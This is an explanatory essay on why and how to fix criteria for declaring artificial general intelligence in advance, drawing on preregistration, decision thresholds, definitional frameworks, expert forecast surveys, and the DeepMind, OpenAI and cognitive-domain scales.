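# Committing in Advance to the Evidence for Artificial General Intelligence

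## Why fix the evidence for AGI before the results arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed his company had reached it (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). That same month, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that it had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026).

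Anyone judging such a statement has to choose the evidence afterwards, when everyone can see which answer each piece of evidence favours. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model behind both remarks, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. An enthusiast can cite the first figure and a sceptic the second without either saying anything false.

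An advance commitment takes that choice away. It is a criterion that people publish, or bind themselves to, before they know the results it will be used to judge. The criterion states in full what a system must do, and under what conditions, to count as AGI or as having a named ability. Companies have written such criteria into contracts and safety policies. Researchers and forecasters have put them into scales, bets and forecasting questions.

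### From a research banner to a contract term

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where Mark Gubrud (1997) warned that self-replicating factories and automated arms production could set off a new arms race. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and able to replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation.

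The phrase then appeared a second time, apparently independently. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book on broadly capable AI with Cassio Pennachin and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) that he asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel had reservations about all three words. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means outside abstract mathematics.

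This small community used the term for a research programme. Its members had persisted through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when talk of thinking machines could ruin a reputation, and they expected machines to pass the human level and keep improving. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. People who hold this view have little use for a test that shows when machines have reached that level.

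Companies have used the term differently, in mission statements and contracts. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which states its mission, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft also attached contractual consequences to AGI, though *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman as saying at the Astra launch that the contractual link no longer existed. When money or a legal right depends on the term, someone has to be able to say whether it applies.

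### Moving the goalposts in both directions

Goalpost-moving means changing a criterion because of the result it gave. Critics of AI do this when they drop a test because a machine has passed it. Writers on AI call this habit the AI effect, and a well-known quip is that AI is whatever nobody has done yet.

Chess is the standard example. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat anyone. He thought programs that good would be "programs of general intelligence" and might well say that they were bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could not discuss poetry, won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hoekenga revisits the meaning of that win in *Mind over Machine*. Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports that after the match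 the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord observed that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations, and said the true test of a machine was the ability to create, such as by writing fiction.

Some critics had reached this view before the machine won, although it can look like a retreat. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* in about 1996, when Kasparov had just beaten an earlier Deep Blue. Davis thought Hofstadter's forecast had already been refuted, because a program "built on the narrowest possible principles" could beat almost anyone. The program could not explain what checkmate was, or answer whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis thought a faster version might soon beat everybody, but that the gap between such a program and a reasoner capable of abstraction would remain. He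 wrote this before the 1997 match, so nobody can fairly accuse him of inventing the objection to escape the result.

Promoters lower the bar for AGI or replace it with another. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, a post from about the start of 2025, Gary Marcus lists four ways they do this: defining AGI by economic output, defining it by profit (Microsoft and OpenAI had reportedly considered a figure of $100 billion), announcing that present systems already qualify, and writing essays about AGI without defining it. His example of a premature announcement is a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do tasks they hadn't been directly trained to do.

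Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, gets part of the history wrong. He treats the economic definition as a departure from older, cognitive ones, and cites OpenAI's phrase of February 2023, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". But the economic definition in OpenAI's charter is five years older than that phrase, and Gubrud's definition of 1997 already mentioned industrial work. OpenAI seems to have used two definitions at once, which is looser than replacing one with another but gives a speaker the same freedom to choose between them. Marcus himself has kept to one wording since May 2023, that AGI must be flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence or beyond it. That wording includes no measure, so honest readers could still disagree about whether a system satisfies it.

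People can also keep the conclusion and change the evidence. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Huang declared AGI twice in 2026. In March he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and in September he cited the launch of Astra. On an August earnings call, he had called the milestone senseless.

### What preregistration has done for science

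Scientists address a closely related problem through preregistration, in which they record a hypothesis and a planned test, usually in a public registry, before they see the data. This prevents them from presenting a pattern they happened to find as one they had predicted, or from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked.

That freedom can greatly raise the chance of a false positive. If a researcher tests a drug that does nothing at the usual 5% significance level, one test has a 5% chance of a false positive. With *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is about 40% for ten tests and 64% for twenty. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn found in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) that just four common liberties, such as dropping a condition or adding more subjects after looking at the results, together raised the false-positive rate to about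 61% in simulations.

Preregistration has a good record, with some qualifications. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, which journals accept based on the study plan alone. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Neither comparison is an experiment, and there are other possible explanations: other things about heart trials changed around 2000, and psychologists may choose the registered format for their riskier ideas. Still, the differences are large, and they are what one would expect if researchers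 had been choosing their tests after seeing the data.

Registering a plan does little if nobody compares the published paper with it. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found misreported outcomes in 58 of them. They sent the journals a letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

The analogy with AGI holds only in part. The people who run a heart trial agree on what a death is, but AGI is a disputed concept, and even its pioneers want different things from it. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that AGI came with language models, since a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, wants a system that learns and reasons better than people do after reading far less. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it made him faster but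 lacked a creative spark. No benchmark score will settle this, because the three disagree about which scores are relevant. Anyone who hasn't accepted a preregistered test of AGI in advance can still say that it was the wrong test.

Testing for AGI also differs from a clinical trial because an AI developer can read a published criterion and train a system to meet it, whereas a patient's arteries do not respond to the trial protocol. Developers also release new models every few months, and each release is another attempt to meet the criterion.

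An advance commitment can replace a question that has no agreed answer ("is this AGI?") with one that does ("does this system meet the criterion that these people published on that date?"). How much we can learn about the first question by answering the second depends on the quality of the test.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl worked out the idea in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. In their account, a single score proves little, and the case for a test grows stronger as its scores match more of what a theory of the trait predicts.

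In people, winning at chess is some evidence of wider ability, because a human champion can also explain the rules, learn another game and hold a conversation. Chess failed as a test of general intelligence in machines because Deep Blue won by searching through moves and had none of those other abilities. Arguments from language need the same caution. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose their speech and still do mathematics or play chess, while Agüera y Arcas argues that these abilities are not so cleanly separated in language models. Which abilities occur together in people is therefore a poor guide to which will occur together in a machine, and anyone who applies a human test to an AI system has to justify it again.

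In *Improving AGI Evaluation*, John Hawkins (2025) links weak tests to shifting goalposts. He argues that researchers have mostly based their tests on intuitions about what intelligence is, and that such tests have performed poorly in the history of AI. He repeats others' observation that poor benchmarks lead people to keep changing their view of which tasks require intelligence. He also sees a mismatch at the centre of the field, where researchers want agents that can do arbitrary human jobs but score them on narrow tasks. If he is right, critics often move the goalposts because they have realized late that a test was bad. This explanation fits chess well, but it is less useful for understanding an executive who names no test at all.

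Hawkins would rather have systems show competence at real work, with safeguards against memorised answers. In one of his examples, developers would train a system only on material that predates the Bitcoin white paper, give it the research that paper drew on, and see whether it could produce an equivalent design. He reports no trial of this proposal. Such a test would rule out one rival explanation of a high score, that the system had seen the answer. It would not show that a system able to do research on paper could also do the many other things people mean by "general".

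Test makers can help by stating the limits of what a score shows. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, a system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize says it aims to measure progress toward systems that learn new skills efficiently. According to AGI Society, it cautions against treating saturation (when leading systems score so near the top that a test no longer tells them apart) as proof of AGI.

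### The eight parts of a commitment

A complete advance commitment states:

1. the claim, meaning the exact proposition that the result will settle;
2. the measure, meaning the test or quantity that will serve as evidence;
3. the threshold, meaning the value on that measure that a system must reach;
4. the test conditions, including time, cost, number of attempts and permitted tools;
5. the date on which the parties fixed the criterion, and any deadline for meeting it;
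6. the adjudicator, meaning the person or body with authority to say whether a system has met it;
7. the trigger, meaning the legal, commercial or safety consequence that follows;
8. the rule for revision, meaning who may change the criterion, on what grounds and until when.

Test conditions are easy to leave out of a commitment, and they can decide the outcome. ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two versions of the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. If someone had committed beforehand to accept 85% as decisive without specifying the harness, each side of the dispute could have cited a score in its favor.

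Hofstadter's remark about chess was speculation, not a commitment, but it shows what happens when parts of a commitment are missing. He gave a claim (general intelligence), a measure (chess) and a threshold (beating anyone). He did not specify how many games, at what speed or against whom. Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997, and a reader could reasonably have asked whether winning one six-game match against one man counted as beating anyone. Hofstadter had appointed no judge to decide, and nobody had a pressing reason to ask, because no payment, contract or safety measure depended on the answer.

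## Deciding what the declaration is for

People can wrongly declare AGI when a system does not meet the criterion, or fail to declare it when a system does. With any imperfect test, raising the threshold makes false declarations rarer but missed ones more common. Whoever writes the criterion therefore has to know which error would do more harm, and that depends on what will happen after the declaration.

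### Five purposes

When the declaration is a scientific claim, scientists have reason to ask for strong evidence. A false declaration misleads other researchers and may divert years of work, while failing to recognize AGI mostly delays a conclusion that further tests will support anyway. Scientists can also publish their results without deciding whether a system is AGI, which a judge or a party to a contract usually can't do.

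In a contract, one party usually gains what the other loses. If a declaration ends a licence, for example, a false declaration takes away something the licence holder paid for, and a missed one lets the holder keep something that should have gone back to the owner. The parties will weigh these errors differently, so they need to agree on the weights before they sign, while neither knows what the evidence will show. If the holder has built products on the licence, a false declaration may be very hard to undo, and the parties may sensibly require near certainty before making one.

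For a safety trigger, by contrast, acting too late is usually worse than acting too early. A company that applies safeguards too early spends money and annoys some customers, but it can relax the safeguards later. If it applies them too late, it may already have released a system that helps people do serious damage.

A law binds people who never agreed to its wording, and courts have to apply it to systems its drafters never saw. Wrongly banning a company's product does far more harm than wrongly requiring the company to file a report, so a single statute might reasonably need two thresholds. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes a further problem for legislators who borrow a definition. The parties to a contract can renegotiate its threshold, but a state that has adopted a laboratory's definition has no comparable say when the laboratory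 revises it.

A wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" damage a forecasting record about equally, so the person settling the question can choose whichever answer is more likely. Forecasters care more about whether the question will have a clear answer, and they prefer quantities with a measurable trend.

### When to declare

A simple rule turns these differences into numbers. Let *F* be the cost of a false declaration and *M* the cost of a missed one, and assume that a correct decision costs nothing. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the system truly meets the criterion. Declaring then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because the declaration is false with probability 1 − *p*. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*. Declaring is cheaper when

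(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Suppose that in a safety policy a missed declaration is nine times as bad as a false one, so *F* = 1 and *M* = 9. The company should declare once the probability passes 10%. In a contract where these values are reversed, so *F* = 9 and *M* = 1, the parties should wait until it passes 90%. When both errors are equally bad, as in a forecast, the threshold is 50%. Only the ratio of *F* to *M* matters, so nobody has to estimate how bad either error is in absolute terms.

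Suppose a system has a 40% chance of meeting the criterion. Under the safety policy, declaring has an expected loss of 0.6 and staying silent has one of 3.6. Under the contract, declaring has an expected loss of 5.4 and staying silent has one of 0.4. The safety team should therefore declare and the contracting parties should not, even though they have the same evidence and may agree on all of it. They will reach opposite decisions whenever the probability is between 10% and 90%, which is where most interesting cases will fall. A shared threshold of 50% wouldn't help, because at 40% the safety team would then stay silent, with six times the expected loss of declaring.

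A safety policy and a commercial contract should not use the same term for their thresholds. If the contract ends a licence when "AGI" is declared, and the safety policy uses the same word, then declaring AGI early out of caution also ends the licence. The company's lawyers will foresee this and press the safety team to wait. Managers who want the licence to end have the opposite incentive, and can cite a cautious safety finding as proof. A company can avoid this conflict by using two terms with separate thresholds, even if both rest on the same test.

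*M* is the harm from missing the event until the next review, so more frequent testing reduces *M* and justifies a higher threshold. When a miss could be catastrophic, the threshold falls close to zero. If *M* is 999 times *F*, for example, the threshold is 0.1%. In such cases the company should probably have the safeguards in place from the start and ask for evidence before removing them. The threshold is also a probability, not a test score, so somebody has to judge how likely it is that a system scoring, say, 85% really has the ability in question. People who began with different expectations will give different answers, but they can reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand which scores will count as a 10% or 90% probability.

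Calculating more carefully won't help if people disagree about what the criterion should be, because the rule deals only with uncertainty about a system. Two people who mean different things by AGI have different values of *p*, and both may be correct.

### What the definitions count

Aguilera Briones groups published definitions by what they count as the achievement, which makes them easier to compare. Two definitions can both use the phrase "human-level" and still belong to different groups if one is based on finished work and the other on how quickly a system learns.

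Many popular definitions count a system as AGI if it matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks. Defenders of this view can argue that a system producing expert work across a wide range of paid occupations is obviously general, and that demanding some deeper kind of generality is needless metaphysics. The weakness of this approach is that the person making the claim usually picks the tasks, and a narrow set of tasks can't show that a system is general.

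Definitions based on economic substitution, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, measure how much human work a system could take over. They suit most people outside the field, who care about AGI largely because of its effect on jobs and production. But a machine can displace workers because it is cheap, without matching their thinking, and some human abilities have no labour market.

Another approach is to judge a system by its cognitive profile. Researchers use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model that divides human mental ability into broad domains, and require a system to match a well-educated adult in all ten domains they test. Psychologists fixed this structure before the argument about AI began, so nobody can drop memory from the list after seeing that a system is bad at it. The approach also draws on a century of experience in building tests. As with any test designed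 for humans, researchers still have to show that the items measure the same thing in a machine.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, judges general intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. A system trained on a vast amount of human writing may score well on a test because the questions resemble its training material. Measuring how much experience it needs to solve unfamiliar problems shows whether it learns efficiently, which high scores on other tests can hide. Critics reply that any such test uses a particular kind of puzzle, and that a system may become good only at that kind.

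Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates systems on a scale of performance and breadth instead of setting a single yes-or-no threshold. Anyone who attaches a trigger to the scale still has to choose a level.

Some people think AGI is not a useful threshold at all. They argue that AI systems can be far better than people at some things and worse at others, so general ability doesn't arrive on any particular day. Any date depends on how much weight someone gives to each ability, and those weights express values. In the strongest version of this view that Aguilera Briones describes, arguments about AGI reflect real conflicts over which abilities matter and which futures are worth building, and an agreed definition would only hide those conflicts. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such terms "essentially contested concepts" because they mix description with approval so thoroughly that competent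 speakers still disagree after the facts are known.

There is also a practical argument for dropping the threshold. An official worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether a system can break into networks, and an employer needs to know whether it can run the payroll. A system could do either without being general, and an official who waited for AGI before acting might act too late. Researchers already study deceptive behaviour, human oversight and dangerous abilities without deciding whether a system counts as AGI.

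This argument is very strong for safety triggers, where the harm comes from particular abilities. It is weaker for questions about the whole labour market, where people want to know how broad a system's abilities are. Those who reject the threshold can still commit in advance by naming the ability that concerns them and leaving out the word AGI.

### Scoring the definitions with DAF-AGI

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones, a researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, published a procedure for comparing such definitions, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI). It is designed for one purpose, settling in public whether a system has met a definition. It has five scored criteria:

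- whether competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome;
- whether it requires breadth across different domains, fixed in advance or shown by transfer to unfamiliar conditions;
- whether it states what part autonomy plays, so that a judge knows if prompted performance is enough;
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as the median adult or the expert;
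- whether it keeps the same meaning over time, with any revision recorded and applied only to later results.

Each definition gets a high, partial or low mark on each criterion. Aguilera Briones does not add up the marks, because a total would hide the disagreements the framework is meant to expose. A separate governance audit, which gives no marks, records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. For the charter definition, the audit records a laboratory with financial interests on both sides of the question, no assigned certifier and no outside appeal.

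| What the definition counts | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy stated | Standard of comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Level on a scale | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Cognitive profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
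| No threshold | Low | – | – | – | – |

No definition scores high on stability. Even the careful ones leave their authors some room to change tasks, weights or versions, which should worry anyone planning to commit to a definition years in advance.

Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could be certified only under the task-performance family of definitions, and only if one accepts that the chosen tasks are broad enough and that the systems really do better on them. The systems ranked as "Emerging" on DeepMind's scale, below the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI. They failed the cognitive-profile definition because of serious weaknesses, especially in storing long-term memories. They failed the learning-efficiency definition because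 the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private problems in ARC-AGI-2. The claim could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence of broad labour substitution, and those who reject the threshold decline to say whether the systems are AGI.

The claim only compares scores on selected tasks, but much of its appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which may lead listeners to picture a person with a full set of abilities, including the ability to remember last week. A speaker who adopted the cognitive-profile definition would have to show that the system has all of those abilities.

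The finding that only one family out of five fits is less striking than it sounds. Aguilera Briones wrote both the framework and the claim, and worded the claim in terms of task performance, so the task-performance family was likely to fit. The definition scored for that family is a composite that no organisation has put forward, and its vagueness helps explain its low marks. A proponent who specified the tasks, the comparison group and the rules in advance would earn higher marks. The same person chose the definitions, sorted them into families and scored them, and nobody has yet tested whether independent scorers would agree. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and calls the exercise a demonstration rather than a validation.

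The evidence is also old for this field. It comes from 2024 and 2025 sources that predate GPT-6 Astra's results on the later ARC-AGI-3, so the verdicts do not carry over to present systems. The list of criteria is still useful to someone drafting a definition, although it is weighted for a public verdict. Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition meant to trigger early protection can tolerate false alarms, and that its users would weigh the criteria differently.

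### How wording moves a forecast

Small differences between definitions can move expert forecasts by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

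The gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Both questions also asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The gap exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys as well, so it is not a fluke of one year. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the organisers assigned respondents to questions at random, so the gap did not arise because different kinds of people answered each question.

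Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. The two questions differed in more than their definitions. Before answering, respondents who got the question about tasks read an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who got the question about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further away. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues also suggested that people may picture physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task", or may read the question as being about adoption, which the survey told them to leave out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a later review of the field, makes the same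 mistake when it describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

In a cleaner experiment within the same survey, the researchers asked the question about tasks in two formats, using the same definition. They gave half the respondents a set of probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half a set of years and asked for the probabilities. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. A criterion that depends on expert opinion therefore has to specify the format of the question as well as the definition.

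These dates record what researchers expected in the autumn of 2023, and expectations have been changing quickly. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from the survey a year before. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed and found that AI experts had underestimated the pace, and that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had underestimated it even more.

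Newer surveys use different definitions, so differences between their dates don't only reflect changes in opinion. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for "human-level machine intelligence" is 2030. The term there means being better than people at every cognitive task, with no mention of cost or physical work, so it differs from the 2047 milestone despite the similar name. The forecasters are also a different group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026), forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" for 2027. This milestone covers only one occupation and is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

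The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel study from April and May, has the most detailed definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

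The words "assuming that this happens" make the forecast conditional. If we treat the median expert as one person, the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional date falls between those years. The forecast is also about when a majority of the panel will agree, which could be some time after the system appears. A footnote to the institute's post describes the AGI question differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is a harder test than beating the 90th percentile, so anyone who quotes the date 2050 should quote the full definition with it.

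## Setting the criterion as a level or a cognitive score

Anyone who wants to judge whether a system is AGI needs a measure, and several groups have published scales for this. Some scales sort systems into levels, and others score them on a set of cognitive abilities. Each scale leaves some decisions to its user, and a user who makes those decisions after seeing the results loses much of the benefit of committing in advance.

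### Google DeepMind's levels

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, eight researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, proposed a scale with two dimensions (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023). Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. They call a system narrow if it handles a clearly limited set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

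| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people do the work) |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
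| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

In September 2025 Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 "Exceptional", so a document that cites the scale should give the version. Rating performance separately from generality deals with the old argument about chess, because Deep Blue's Level 4 rank for performance implies nothing about how general it was.

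The scale follows from six principles, which the researchers drew from a review of nine earlier definitions and related ideas. A definition of AGI should:

- concern what a system can do, whatever process it uses, which leaves out consciousness and humanlike thinking;
- cover both generality and performance;
- require cognitive tasks, and "metacognitive" ones such as learning a skill or knowing when to ask for help, but no physical tasks;
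- ask what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use;
- rely on realistic tasks that people value, even if they are hard to score automatically;
- describe a path with several stages instead of one endpoint.

The fourth principle of Morris and colleagues is that a demonstration should be enough to meet the definition of AGI, without deployment. This matters a good deal in a contract or a law. If the definition required deployment, a company could delay meeting it by keeping a system in the laboratory, and a regulator could delay it by refusing a permit.

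"Levels of AGI" rated the leading language models, as of September 2023, Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made them Level 1 overall, or "Emerging AGI". The paper also placed other definitions of AGI on its scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, by which the models of 2023 were already AGI, matches Level 1. Most earlier definitions fit Level 2, and the one in OpenAI's charter is closer to Level 4.

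The names of the levels can mislead a careless drafter. Every general system from Level 1 to Level 4 has "AGI" in its label, so ChatGPT would have met a criterion of "any level of AGI on DeepMind's scale" in 2023. The paper *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) mistakenly reports that the DeepMind group classed existing systems as "Competent" narrow AI and not as any level of AGI. The original table does list language models as Competent for a few tasks, but it also lists them as Emerging AGI.

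#### What the levels leave open

Morris and colleagues did not build a test. They left open which tasks should count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They write that a system passing "the majority" of the tasks at a level can be assumed to have that level, but also that the required share will probably be very high, though short of 100%. On a set of 200 tasks, a majority is 101 and 90% is 180, so people could disagree about whether a system that passed 140 had reached the level, and both sides could cite the paper.

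They also want a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks. This makes it harder for a developer to train for the test, but it also lets a determined critic add tasks until the system fails. A commitment that uses this idea should specify the procedure for adding tasks and a date after which nobody may add any.

The phrase "skilled adults" raises further problems. Each task's comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The researchers do not say how much skill a person needs to be included. Suppose that one adult in ten can program, and that a system programs better than everyone who can't and than a fifth of those who can. The system is at the 20th percentile of programmers, well short of Competent, but at the 92nd percentile of all adults, which would make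 it an Expert.

The researchers seem to have mixed up these groups. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. Under their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw and required it to match the top tenth of them.

The table also has only two columns for generality, so a system that can do half of all office work may fall in the same column as one that can do nearly all of it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead sets out graded levels of generality for AI agents. Finer grades would make the scale more informative, but each boundary would need its own list of tasks.

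### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI showed its staff a different scale on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the levels from a company document:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization.

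OpenAI said a Reasoner should handle basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, an Agent should be able to spend several days acting for a user. OpenAI told employees it was at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, objected that the scale does not mention AGI. A reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would claim to have reached AGI at Level 4, Level 5 or some level it hadn't mentioned. The omission mattered because OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI.

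The order of OpenAI's levels is also a problem, because each level describes a kind of use, and it isn't clear that a higher level demands more of the same abilities as a lower one. A courier can act on other people's behalf for days without a doctorate, and a bakery can run for a century without inventing anything. A system might do the work of some organizations (Level 5) while being useless as an inventor (Level 4), and OpenAI's published descriptions include no rule for placing it. This cannot happen on DeepMind's scale, because anything at the 99th percentile is also above the 90th.

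The levels make more sense as a plan for products than as a criterion, since each one names something a customer would notice. To serve as a criterion, they would need much more detail. For example, a program that checks a web page every hour for a week would meet a level defined as acting for a user for several days. To exclude it, an author would have to state the tasks, the success rate and how much help a person may give. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) likewise criticizes ladders of agents, reasoners and organizations in general for describing stages without giving a way to measure them.

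### A score for ten cognitive domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to a usable test. It requires a system to have at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, whose own one-sentence definition has no measure, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the score.

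Psychologists built the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory by giving many people many different tests and looking for scores that rose and fell together, a method called factor analysis. If people who do well on one test of word knowledge also tend to do well on others, the tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones below those. Most major individual intelligence tests now follow this arrangement.

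The researchers adapted ten broad abilities for machines and made each worth 10 points.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
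| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

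#### How a system earns points

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities worth a few points each, and most of these have a cut-off. In science, for example, a system gets one point if it earns the top mark in one subject in the exams that American high-school students take for college credit, and two points if it does so in two or more. For induction, the researchers use two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles that require working out the rule behind a pattern. A system below the human median gets no points, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets one, and one at or above the 90th gets two. Each system is scored once with the puzzles in words and once with pictures, for a maximum of four points.

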